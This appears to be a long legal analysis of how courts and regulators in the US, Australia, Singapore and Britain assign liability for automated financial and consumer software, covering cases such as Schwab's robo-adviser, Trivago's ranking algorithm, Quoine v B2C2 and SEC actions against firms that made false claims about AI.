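In July 2021 Schwab announced that it had set aside $200 million for the SEC's investigation. That September three clients, Lauren Barbiero and Kimberly and William Lopez, sued in federal court in California on behalf of everyone who had held an account in the previous four years. They brought state-law claims for breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition and negligent misrepresentation of the service.

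Schwab's clients had little choice but to sue under state law. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can ask a court to cancel an illegal advisory contract but cannot sue for damages under section 206. Private investors can sue under the SEC's general antifraud rule, but they have to prove scienter. Under federal law, then, Schwab's clients could not use the negligence standard that made the SEC's case against Schwab fairly easy.

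State law has its own obstacle, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. Congress passed it to stop investors from avoiding federal limits on securities suits by bringing the same claims under state law. It bars a class action if four conditions hold, according to the US Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*:

- The suit seeks damages for more than 50 people, or for a named plaintiff and others in the same position.
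- It relies on state law.
- It alleges a misrepresentation, a material omission or a deceptive device.
- The deception was "in connection with the purchase or sale of a covered security", a category that includes exchange-traded funds.

Schwab asked the court to dismiss the case on this ground, arguing that the plaintiffs had repackaged an ordinary claim of securities deception, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schwab Asks Court to Dismiss Class-Action Suit Over Cash Sweeps* (2021). It added that the claim would fail anyway because clients had seen and approved the cash share before investing.

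InvestmentNews' *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser* (2022) reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton agreed that the statute barred the whole complaint. She dismissed it with prejudice on 7 June 2022 (Mealey's, 2022), so the plaintiffs could not file it again. Schwab called the complaint "meritless", but the judge had not ruled on its merits. The SEC published its order six days after the dismissal.

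The plaintiffs appealed, arguing that some of their claims did not require proof of a misrepresentation. They lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Lauren Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2023). The court looked at the substance of the complaint, which accused Schwab of charging an "undeclared fee", and treated that accusation as a claim of deception regardless of its legal label.

The plaintiffs also argued that any deception was not material to a decision to buy or sell securities. The court disagreed. It reasoned that because the accounts could hold only cash and covered securities, the complaint about too much cash amounted to a claim that Schwab should have traded the funds differently.

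The statute applied even though Schwab had placed the trades. It applies only if the deception matters to a trading decision by someone other than the deceiver, and the court found that the clients had control over Schwab's trading on their behalf. The court contrasted them with trust beneficiaries who have no say in how the trustee invests their money. "Control" is a generous description of the role of a robo-adviser's client, who fills in a questionnaire and approves a portfolio.

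The ruling is not binding precedent, but other courts have reasoned similarly. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, applied the statute to a class action accusing an adviser of breaching its fiduciary duty under Georgia law, according to Securities Law Alert's *Eleventh Circuit* (2022).

The statute has a perverse effect in cases like Schwab's, because evidence that an adviser deceived clients about their investments also strengthens the argument for barring their class action under state law. Clients can still sue alone or in groups of 50 or fewer. But a client who lost $300 a year would have lost about $1,100 over the period in the SEC's order, which is too little to pay for a lawsuit against Schwab. The statute doesn't stop state regulators from bringing their own cases.

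Clients have had more success suing under their contracts over the interest rate on their cash. These suits involve brokerage accounts generally, and the plaintiffs do not have to argue that anyone should have traded securities differently. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York allowed Merrill Lynch customers to sue as a class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merrill Lynch Clients Get Class Certification in Cash Sweep Suit* (2026). A month later another judge there let a contract claim against UBS proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Fails to Escape Clients’ Class Suit Over Cash Sweep Program* (2026). But a Minnesota court dismissed a similar case in January, according to Orrick's *District court sides with bank, dismisses putative class action over ‘cash-sweep’ program* (2026). In *In re Wells Fargo Cash Sweep Litigation* (2026), a federal judge in the Northern District of California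 refused to certify a class but let the plaintiffs try again.

Schwab's robo-adviser clients got their money through the SEC, with the whole $187 million going into a fund for them. On 30 December 2022, the administrator mailed cheques to clients owed at least $5 per account. One couple received $1,873, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schwab Sends Settlement Checks to Robo-Advisor Clients* (2023). Only people who held an account between March 2015 and November 2018 qualified. Going by the dates in their complaint, Barbiero and the Lopezes all joined later, so they would have received nothing from the fund or from their lawsuit.

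Schwab fixed its disclosures but continued to hold part of clients' assets in cash. The trade magazine Financial Advisor reported that cash still averaged 10 percent of their assets after the settlement and that Schwab had no plans to change this. David Goldstone, an analyst at a rival wealth manager, told the magazine that clients could work out what they were paying only in hindsight, because the cost depended on how other investments performed. In April 2026 Schwab still advertised the service with no advisory fee. Its page on costs now adds that some alternatives to cash outside the program pay a higher yield.

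## Whose knowledge counts when software acts: rulings outside the United States, 2018 to 2024

Schwab's clients could see how much cash they held, but not that Schwab had chosen the amount to earn money for its bank. Similarly, Australians who looked for hotels on the price-comparison site Trivago could see which offer it put forward, but not how much the booking site behind that offer was paying for the click.

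The SEC's case against Schwab relied on rules that require at least negligence. The Federal Court of Australia held Trivago liable without deciding what anyone at the company knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal examined the programmer's state of mind in a dispute over cryptocurrency trades. Two judges of Australia's highest court reasoned that a company's systems can show what it knows and intends.

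### How Trivago chose the green price

Trivago's television advertisements in Australia promised "your ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the website displayed one offer in large green type with a green "View Deal" button, and up to three others in smaller type beside it. The website was free for users. Booking sites paid Trivago each time a user clicked on one of their offers, and they bid against each other on the amount per click. If a site bid less than Trivago's minimum, Trivago did not show that site's offer, even if it was the cheapest.

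Trivago's algorithm scored each offer mainly on the price of the room and the size of the bid, and showed the highest-scoring offer in green. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), two computer scientists reported to the Federal Court of Australia on Trivago's data for four cities on three dates. They agreed that in 66.8 percent of listings, the offer in green was more expensive than another offer. The table shows the price differences.

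| Green offer compared with the cheapest offer | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% dearer | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% dearer | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% dearer | 9.4% |
| 10% to 20% dearer | 8.6% |
| More than 20% dearer | 2.7% |

Most of the gaps were small. But in 95.9 percent of the cases where the green offer was not the cheapest, its booking site had bid more than the cheapest offer's site.

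The experts disagreed about how much the bids mattered overall. Bajanov, the witness for Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), trained a model to predict which offers had won. By his measure, the bid had a relative importance of 53 to 59 percent and the room price had 1 percent or less. Parkes, Trivago's witness, changed the prices and bids and recalculated which offers would win. He put price at 46 to 60 percent and the bid at 34 to 45 percent.

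Parkes illustrated the difference with the apartments in his neighbourhood, which all rent for about the same amount because nobody visits one that costs more. In a model of which apartments people choose, natural light would therefore appear to matter and rent would not, even though people had already ruled out the expensive apartments. Hotel offers worked in much the same way, since serious contenders for the green position had similar prices and the bid often decided between them.

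Justice Moshinsky thought each method answered a different question, and he did not choose between them. Even on Parkes's figures, the bid was a very significant factor. Those figures would accurately describe the algorithm, but a user could not learn from them why one offer had ranked above a cheaper one.

Trivago also argued that a high bid might indicate a better offer. Parkes compared green offers with cheaper ones on the site and found that they differed 87 percent of the time in features such as free cancellation or breakfast. The statistically significant differences favoured the green offer. The judge was not persuaded, because neither expert could see how booking sites decided what to bid, and Parkes had not estimated what the features were worth. Trivago did not call any of its own staff to explain how the system worked.

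### Misleading without meaning to

The judge inferred from the colour, type size and surrounding white space that Trivago's website was presenting the green offer as the cheapest or the best, although the site did not say so in words. Trivago was liable for both this message and its television advertisements. The advertisements made claims about the system, and Trivago admitted that those about finding the cheapest rates were misleading. The green offer was closer to a statement generated by the system, because software selected the offer each time, although people had designed the layout that conveyed the message.

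Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits businesses from conduct that misleads or deceives, or is likely to. Courts apply an objective test, asking what the conduct would convey to an ordinary, reasonable member of the audience and whether that would lead such a person into error. The ACCC did not have to prove that Trivago meant to mislead anyone or had been careless, or even that a particular user had believed the message. Because liability is strict, a company that had tested its ranking thoroughly and honestly thought the display was fair could still have broken the law. The Australian Consumer Law does not cover financial services, but the Act under which ASIC operates has a nearly identical prohibition that does.

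Even under a strict rule, a company is liable only for statements it makes itself. In *Google Inc v ACCC* (2013), the High Court of Australia decided that Google was not responsible for misleading claims in sponsored links, because advertisers had written them and Google had only passed them on. In the Trivago case, booking sites supplied the hotel prices, but Trivago chose which one to promote and how to display it, so the court treated the result as Trivago's own conduct. A Canadian tribunal later took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treating a chatbot's answer as the airline's.

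Trivago tried to disclose the payments. From October 2017, a user who rested the mouse on an information button could read that the ranking took account of "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites". The judge doubted that many users would find this text and thought it too opaque to help those who did. The text did not say that Trivago received the money, that each click triggered a payment, or how much the payments affected the ranking.

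In December 2017 Trivago also began to show the lowest price from its longer list of deals, in small black type on the same screen. Some users could then see that the green offer was not the cheapest, but the judge held that the display was still misleading because they could reasonably assume the green offer was better in some other way. A label beside the green price, saying that booking sites pay for their position and that cheaper offers may be available, would have been more likely to correct that impression. A correction has to be more prominent when the main message is more misleading.

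Trivago appealed and lost in the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). When setting the penalty, the court could consider whether the company had acted deliberately. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Justice Moshinsky found that Trivago had designed its website and algorithm intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental". The ACCC wanted a further finding on the company's state of mind, but he doubted that the evidence was sufficient and saw no need to decide.

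The judge ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had suggested no more than A$15 million. Users had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest, and had overpaid by roughly A$30 million for the rooms they booked. Trivago had earned at least A$53 million more from those clicks than it would have if users had chosen the cheapest offers. Trivago argued that its profit on this sum was only about A$1.7 million because it spent most of its revenue on advertising. The judge replied that the advertising had brought in more users, so most of the extra revenue was a benefit too. He also thought a penalty of A$15 million would look like an acceptable cost of doing business.

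### What the programmer knew in Quoine v B2C2

A judge applying a strict liability rule can leave the company's state of mind undecided, as Justice Moshinsky did, but the outcome of a dispute about a contract made by mistake may depend on it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 trades that two sets of software made without human involvement.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98 percent of the orders that kept its market liquid. B2C2, an English company, traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software worked out its prices from other traders' orders and would have stopped if there were too few, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. Ether was then trading at around 0.04 bitcoin.

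On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the program stopped placing new orders. By 19 April the market was so thin that Quoine's platform calculated that two customers, who had borrowed ether to trade with, no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

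Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract may not bind someone who was mistaken about its terms if the other side knew of the mistake. Singapore courts can also give relief if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning.

In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge asked what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended when he wrote the relevant code. Four of the five appeal judges agreed that the programmer's knowledge was what counted, because the software was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, and it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do.

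However, the majority changed the relevant period, saying a court should consider what the programmer, or whoever was running the program, knew at any point until the contract was made. Otherwise a trader could discover that its software was exploiting other people's errors, leave it running and still claim ignorance.

The majority said a programmer did not have to foresee the particular mistake, answering critics of the trial judgment who had objected that no programmer can do so months in advance. It was enough if he knew, or ought to have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and was acting to take advantage of that.

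Boonen did not meet this description. He had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he had not considered customers who traded with borrowed ether. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown", which suggested to the majority that he was surprised. B2C2 won its contract claim but lost a separate claim for breach of trust.

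The majority did not strictly need its test of the programmer's knowledge to reach its result. The judges had already concluded that the two customers were mistaken about whether Quoine's platform would work properly, not about the terms of the trades. They considered Boonen's knowledge in case that conclusion was wrong or incomplete. Later courts could therefore give this well-known test less weight.

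### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former British judge who sat on the case, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 did see it the next morning. He accepted that no one was mistaken about a term in the usual sense, so he relied on the court's more flexible power to undo an unfair bargain. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them should not have to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

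The majority considered this approach artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade through software, knowing that they would not see the terms in advance, and neither had negotiated a right to review trades before they became final. Lord Mance accepted that suitable contract terms could have dealt with the problem, but pointed out that the same is often true of misrepresentation and duress, and courts still give relief for those. He thought courts should be able to reverse the trades even if no one had been at fault, as might have been the case if a mouse had eaten a cable at Quoine's office.

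His argument is stronger on fairness in this case, since B2C2 received a windfall and reversing the trades quickly did not seem to harm anyone else. But the majority's rule is easier to apply in a fast market, where the buyer may already have resold what it bought.

Neither judgment concerned a false statement, so neither settles who is liable for one. Suppose an AI assistant tells a user that an ordinary savings account pays 50 percent interest. If liability depended on knowledge, the majority's approach would require someone who built or ran the assistant to have known about errors of this kind. A company that received complaints about the answer and didn't correct it would face liability, as Rosenberg did after he learned of his coding error. On Lord Mance's approach, a court might treat the company as knowing whatever a competent banker would notice in the answer, which would come close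 to strict liability for obvious errors. But Lord Mance proposed his test for undoing a windfall, and a court might hesitate to use it to punish someone.

The law firm Kingsley Napley noted that the case would have been much harder if B2C2's software had set its own price limits. The trial judge also expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of their own". Determinism may not be the most useful dividing line, because an engineer can configure a language model to give the same answer every time to the same question without knowing what that answer will be. Boonen, by contrast, chose the number 10 himself, so it made sense to ask him why.

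### A company's systems as evidence of its intentions

Another way to establish what a company knew is to find a senior person whose mind counts as the company's. This is difficult if knowledge is spread across many employees, or if software does the work and nobody looks at the results. As an alternative, Bant (2024) argues in *Systems Intentionality* that a company reveals its state of mind through its systems, policies and practices as they actually operate. If a business keeps running a system that predictably harms customers, a court can treat the harm as intended by the business without finding an executive who wanted it.

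Bant's theory reached Australia's highest court in a case about student loans. Productivity Partners, which traded as Captain Cook College, offered online courses that students could pay for with government loans. It removed two controls on enrolment. According to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, the college claimed and kept about A$54 million in loan revenue for students who were unsuitable or did not realise they had enrolled. The ACCC accused the college of unconscionable conduct and its chief executive of being "knowingly concerned" in it. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* explains this form of personal liability. The college and its chief executive both lost at trial and on appeal.

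All seven judges of the High Court of Australia dismissed the final appeals in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Bant's summary, on the University of Western Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* page, names only Justices Gordon and Edelman, who wrote separately, as having cited her model and decided consistently with it. Some commentary overstated the court's adoption of her theory. YourLifeChoices' *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* reported that the High Court had found that corporations "think, and act, directly through their systems".

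The reasoning of two judges out of seven is not binding, but it may still be influential because they arguably framed it broadly enough to apply across civil and criminal law, as Bant (2024) pointed out two days after the ruling in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*. In *High Court decision a 'game changer' for corporate fraudsters* (Neilson, 2024), she said the decision opened the door to penalising companies for "knowing and deliberate" strategies that prey on people.

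The college was also a fairly easy case for the theory, because people had decided to remove the controls and the chief executive knew enough to be personally liable. The theory would matter more where no such person can be identified, as in Trivago. Justice Moshinsky doubted that he had enough evidence about the company's state of mind, although he accepted that the misleading conduct was systemic and a product of its business model. Trivago's own data showed how often more expensive offers came first, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*. A judge who followed Bant might have inferred a purpose from those facts alone.

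Such inferences can be wrong, because a system can keep producing a result that nobody wanted. One of Betterment's coding errors switched off a service in at least 150 accounts for almost three years, and it would be strange to conclude that Betterment intended this. The theory works only if a court can separate a company's design from its defects. To do that, the court may have to ask what particular people noticed and when, which is the inquiry Bant hoped to avoid. Hindsight is also a risk, because a harmful result often looks predictable once it has happened.

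A further difficulty is that the college broke a law against unconscionable conduct, which is a vague standard. *Birds and unconscionability* (2024) reproduces Justice Edelman's observation that critics had called unconscionability no more useful a category than "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. If a court draws an uncertain inference about a company's purpose and then applies such a standard, businesses will struggle to predict the outcome. A ban on misleading statements is more precise, and in Australia it does not require proof of purpose.

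For a language model, the relevant system would probably include the company's procedures as well as the software. Although developers do not choose each false answer, they choose what to test, which complaints to investigate and whether to release a model with a known fault. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant extends her approach to government bodies, partly because they are automating core functions and it makes less sense to look for what an individual minister or official knew.

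Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, begin with the AI system rather than the company. They argue that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and have never simply reported what is in someone's head. On this view, a machine's lack of a mind need not stop the law from dealing with conduct that looks intentional. This helps explain how a court could reach such a result, but not which company should pay if one built the model and another put it in a product.

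### Promises about automated investing in Britain

*Tyndaris v VWM* was an English dispute about what one man had told another, so a theory of corporate intention would have been of little use. In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to run an account for VWM using an AI system called K1. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments*, VWM wanted trading without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. Aegon had used much the same sales pitch for the untested models it called "emotionless".

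The argument centred on K1's stop-loss, the point at which an investor sells to prevent further losses. After one such sale, the American stock market recovered within hours. Li, the investor behind VWM, claimed Tyndaris had told him that K1 would use "deep-learning capability" to set an appropriate stop-loss each day. Costa, who ran Tyndaris, denied this and said he had told Li that humans would set it. Mattes, whose company developed K1, said in an interview for Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* that K1 was never designed to choose stop-losses and only produced signals about market sentiment.

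If Li's account was right, Tyndaris made a false statement about its system, however well K1 performed, whereas on Costa's account Li could complain about a badly chosen number but not about a false statement. English law would not have required Li's side to prove an intent to deceive. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone who enters a contract because of the other party's false statement can claim damages for a form of negligence, unless that party proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. No published judgment appears to have decided whose account was right. A written list of the decisions K1 would make and those left to people might have prevented the dispute.

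In May 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority published a review of automated services for ordinary investors, covering seven firms that managed portfolios online and three that gave automated advice. Most of the portfolio managers had described their services and fees unclearly, and some had compared their fees with competitors' in ways that could mislead. Many of the firms had not properly assessed what their clients knew about investing or how much they could afford to lose. The regulator did not name the firms, but it told the industry that an automated service has to meet the same standards as a human adviser.

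## False claims about AI and a withdrawn rule on persuasive software, 2020 to 2026

Unlike the firms in the FCA's review, the American share-trading app Robinhood said it did not advise anyone, because its customers picked their own trades. In December 2020 the Massachusetts securities regulator filed a complaint about how the app encouraged customers to trade, citing the confetti that fell down the screen after a trade, the lists of popular shares and the frequent notifications.

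The regulator accused Robinhood of giving unsuitable advice to unsophisticated investors, which it considered "unethical or dishonest conduct" under state law, according to Justia's *Robinhood Financial LLC v. Secretary of the Commonwealth*. The regulator did not have to show that any of the prompts was false. An accurate list of popular shares can still lead a beginner to buy something she doesn't understand.

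The complaint relied partly on a rule that Massachusetts adopted in March 2020. The rule gives brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers much the same fiduciary duty as advisers. Robinhood challenged it, and a trial court struck it down in March 2022, according to Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts High Court Ruling Raises Standard of Care Stakes for Broker-Dealers*. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, restored it in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (2023). The court held that the regulator had authority to make the rule and that the SEC's standard for brokers did not override it, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Securities fiduciary duty rule broker-dealers*. The rule protects Massachusetts customers even if a broker in another state makes the recommendation online, as Brumme (2024) explained in *SJC Holds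 Broker-Dealers Serving Massachusetts Customers to a Fiduciary Standard*.

The court decided only that the rule was valid. The rule applies to recommendations, and Robinhood could still have argued that showing confetti was not a recommendation. Robinhood settled in January 2024, and no court decided whether its prompts were advice. It agreed to pay $7.5 million, which also settled a separate case over a data breach, and to change how its app prompted customers.

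### The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics

Federal law left a similar gap. Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's 2019 conduct rule for brokers, covers recommendations to ordinary customers. In 2021 the SEC asked for comments on game-like features in investing apps and received more than 2,300. Robinhood replied that Regulation Best Interest did not apply to a "self-directed" service like its own. One commenter, a professional game designer, had given up such apps because they took too much time for little gain. He thought friends who had started day trading because of the apps talked "more like gamblers than actual investors".

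The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) was the agency's attempt to close this gap, though it went much further. The commissioners approved the proposal three to two, along party lines, according to the ICI, the fund industry's trade body. It would have applied whenever a broker or registered adviser used a "covered technology" in dealing with investors. The SEC defined this as any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes".

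The SEC's rule would have covered large language models, tools that studied a customer's browsing to choose research reports for her, and spreadsheets that used past market returns to recommend a mix of assets. It would have applied whether the firm had built the technology or licensed it, so a broker could not have blamed the developer of its chatbot. The rule would have excluded technology that only informs investors, such as a web page displaying an account balance, and chatbots that only reset passwords.

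A firm would have had to follow three steps:

- Examine each use of the technology, including reasonably foreseeable ones, for any way in which it took the firm's own interests into account.
- Decide whether this put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's.
- If so, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

Disclosing the conflict and obtaining the client's consent would not have been enough. The SEC's main reason was that software can learn each customer's habits, treat every customer differently and change its behaviour over time, so an accurate disclosure would be long, technical and variable. The software can also send slanted advice to a very large number of people before anyone at the firm notices. But the same technology makes conflicts easier to measure, because a firm can run a model twice, changing only one factor, and compare the results.

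The SEC's proposal covered unintended conflicts of interest. Suppose a broker's software compares the broker's own fund with an identical one from a rival. Both charge 0.2 percent, but the software has an old figure of 0.5 percent for the rival's fund, so it recommends the broker's. The proposal would have required the firm to find and correct the problem.

If the outdated figure had belonged to the broker's own fund, the software would have recommended a rival's fund instead. The SEC said this would not be a conflict under the proposal, though the firm's other duties would still apply. The proposed rule was therefore about loyalty to the client and would have done little about accuracy, since a chatbot that invented facts without favouring its owner could have complied.

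The SEC used Schwab's cash allocations as an example. The agency's 2022 case against Schwab had concerned only what the firm told clients. Under the proposal, a firm in Schwab's position would have had to ask whether the allocation put the firm's interests ahead of its clients'. If it did, the firm would have had to change the allocation or offset its effect, even if its brochure fully disclosed the conflict.

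### The objections and the withdrawal

Much of the criticism concerned the proposal's breadth. Mark Uyeda, one of the two dissenting commissioners, thought it might extend to a pocket calculator or even an abacus (*Statement on the Proposals re*, 2023). A firm would then have to document why its calculator had no conflicts of interest. The SEC had invited this objection by including spreadsheets. Firms with simple tools would still have had to review them, though the review could have been simpler.

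*Through the Looking Glass*, by the other dissenter, Hester Peirce (2023), objected most strongly to the SEC's treatment of disclosure. American securities law assumes that informed investors can decide for themselves, and she thought the SEC was now treating them as helpless against psychological manipulation. Her criticism was only partly fair. The SEC did discuss how software could exploit people's habits, but it also argued that no document could keep up with a constantly changing system. That argument doesn't depend on investors being gullible, because a firm can't tell customers how its software will treat them next month if it doesn't know itself.

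Peirce also raised a harder problem that follows from that reply. A model may use thousands of factors, one of which might favour the firm without anyone being able to see it, and it is unclear how much testing would be enough to rule this out. The SEC acknowledged that a firm might be unable to identify every conflict in a model it could not explain. Such a firm would have had to modify the model or stop using it with investors. The SEC estimated that a firm with complex technology would need 350 hours of initial work, which Peirce found hard to reconcile with the process the SEC described.

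Both dissenters also thought existing duties were sufficient. Uyeda suggested that if the SEC was worried about prompts that fell short of recommendations, it should have written a narrower rule for them. The SEC had listed a nearly identical rule among the alternatives it considered. Such a rule would have addressed the Robinhood problem without requiring advisers to examine every spreadsheet. *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC's Predictive Data Proposal*, from the Office of Rep. Ann Wagner, quotes a letter in which some members of Congress objected that the SEC was trying to become a technology regulator without asking for the authority.

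In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) stated only that the agency did not intend to adopt the rules and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act in any of these areas. It did not judge the arguments. Advisers still have a fiduciary duty when they use software, and brokers must still address conflicts in their recommendations. A broker's app that nudges customers without recommending anything remains outside Regulation Best Interest, though the laws against fraud still apply to it.

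### Companies that invented their AI

While the SEC was considering how persuasive software might become, it was also investigating firms that claimed to use AI they did not have. In March 2024 it settled with two small advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false or misleading claims about their use of AI. They paid $400,000 in total, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

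Delphia, based in Toronto, told clients that it used machine learning on their personal data, such as their spending and social media activity, to help it choose investments. The SEC found that it had never done so. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but continued to make similar claims until 2023. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not produce evidence for the claim. It also advertised tax-loss harvesting but did not offer it, unlike Wealthfront, which had misdescribed a service that it did provide.

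As with Aegon, the SEC relied on sections 206(2) and 206(4), although Delphia's admission to the examiners might have supported a more serious charge. Delphia could have stayed within the law by saying that it hoped to use clients' data one day, or by saying nothing about the data.

Rimar Capital's case involved more deception and led to charges against individuals. In October 2024 the SEC found that its owner, Itai Liptz, and a board member, Clifford Boro, had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors, partly by falsely claiming that Rimar had an AI platform for trading shares and cryptocurrencies. Some of the charges were brought under general antifraud provisions that require scienter.

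Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that the app's AI could complete purchases on other companies' websites without human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York alleged that the actual automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines had been filling in the orders by hand. They charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, both of which require intent, and the SEC sued him the same day. The alleged victims were the investors, and shoppers who received the right items had little reason to care whether a person or software had placed the order.

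| Case | Claim about AI | State of mind required | Sanction or charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | It used clients' data to choose investments | Negligence | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the first regulated AI adviser | Negligence | $175,000 penalty |
| Rimar, 2024 | It had an AI trading platform | Scienter for some charges | Liptz: $250,000 penalty, $213,611 repaid and a bar. Boro: $60,000 penalty |
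| Nate's founder, 2025 | AI completed purchases unaided | Intent for the criminal charges | Criminal charges and an SEC lawsuit |

These cases were easy to prove because each company claimed to do something specific that it did not do. A bare claim to "use AI" would be much harder to disprove, since people apply the term to anything from a statistical formula to a language model. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a nonbinding recommendation that companies issuing securities define what they mean by AI, EconoTimes reported. SEC staff had said in June 2024 that companies need a reasonable basis for their claims about AI's prospects, but the statement was not a rule.

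### Zoe Financial's salespeople overrode its algorithm

Zoe Financial, a New York firm that matches people with financial advisers, did have the software it described. Customers filled in a questionnaire about their age, goals, assets, income and location, and an algorithm ranked advisers from a network of 128 to 225 firms. Advisers who won clients this way paid Zoe part of their fees.

In January 2023 Zoe launched Zoe Wealth, a platform advisers could use to manage their clients' accounts. Zoe charged these advisers a further fee based on the assets involved, so it earned more if it referred a customer to an adviser who used the platform. Zoe did not tell customers this, according to *SEC fines Zoe Financial $450K over undisclosed referral conflict* (Almazora, 2026). A former vice president told one adviser that he wouldn't "call it a quid pro quo", but that firms using Zoe Wealth would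 obviously get more referrals.

The matching algorithm did not factor in whether an adviser used the platform. The conflict arose from Zoe's salespeople. They telephoned customers who had not booked a call with any of their matches, and often suggested other advisers. About 46 percent of customers who hired an adviser from the network chose one who was not among their original matches. Some salespeople knew which advisers used Zoe Wealth, and the firm gave them no specific guidance on what they could take into account.

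The software mattered to the case because Zoe claimed that it made referrals "solely based on" customers' answers to its questions. Zoe said this was how it managed a separate conflict of interest, which arose because some advisory firms in the network held indirect stakes in Zoe. The claim apparently described the algorithm accurately but not the service, because the salespeople could recommend someone else for other reasons. An engineer who compared Zoe's disclosure with its code, as Betterment's engineers now do for their own company, might have found nothing wrong.

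Zoe first mentioned the platform in its referral brochure in October 2024, when it reserved the right to require advisers to use the platform. The SEC found this disclosure inadequate because it did not reveal that Zoe stood to gain. Zoe did not disclose until late December, two years after it could have, that it had an "incentive" to refer people to advisers on the platform. It settled in September 2026 for $450,000 without admitting the findings. Its revised compliance manual bars salespeople from choosing which advisers to recommend, so the algorithm makes that choice.

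The withdrawn proposal probably would not have covered this conflict, because the algorithm did not factor in Zoe's interests. The SEC instead applied the ordinary duty to disclose conflicts, which somewhat supports the dissenters' view that existing law was enough.

In another recent case much like Schwab's, a robo-adviser with about 80,000 clients and $1.4 billion in assets put 30 percent of the money in its "cash-enhanced" accounts in cash, partly so that its affiliates could make up for the advisory fee it did not charge. It told clients that it managed the accounts according to modern portfolio theory, but this was true only of the other 70 percent, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*. The firm paid a $500,000 penalty for violating section 206(2), and the SEC charged no individuals, according to McDermott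 Will & Emery's *SEC charges firm for alleged conflicts disclosure failures*. The penalty was about $360 per $1 million of assets, roughly a seventh of Schwab's rate.

### Fewer SEC cases, with more attention to fraud

The SEC announced Zoe's settlement two days before the end of its fiscal year. It brought far fewer cases that year than before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

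| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Money ordered | Returned to harmed investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $8.2 billion | $345 million |
| 2025 | 456 | $17.9 billion ($2.7 billion as the SEC adjusts it) | $262 million |
| 2026 | 348 | $1.095 billion | $731 million |

Even the total of 348 actions may overstate how closely the SEC was watching ordinary advisers. In August 2026 alone, it brought 38 actions against entities that allegedly filed false Forms ADV to pass as American advisers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). Those actions make up about a ninth of the year's total, and they concern impostors, not firms that misdescribed their software.

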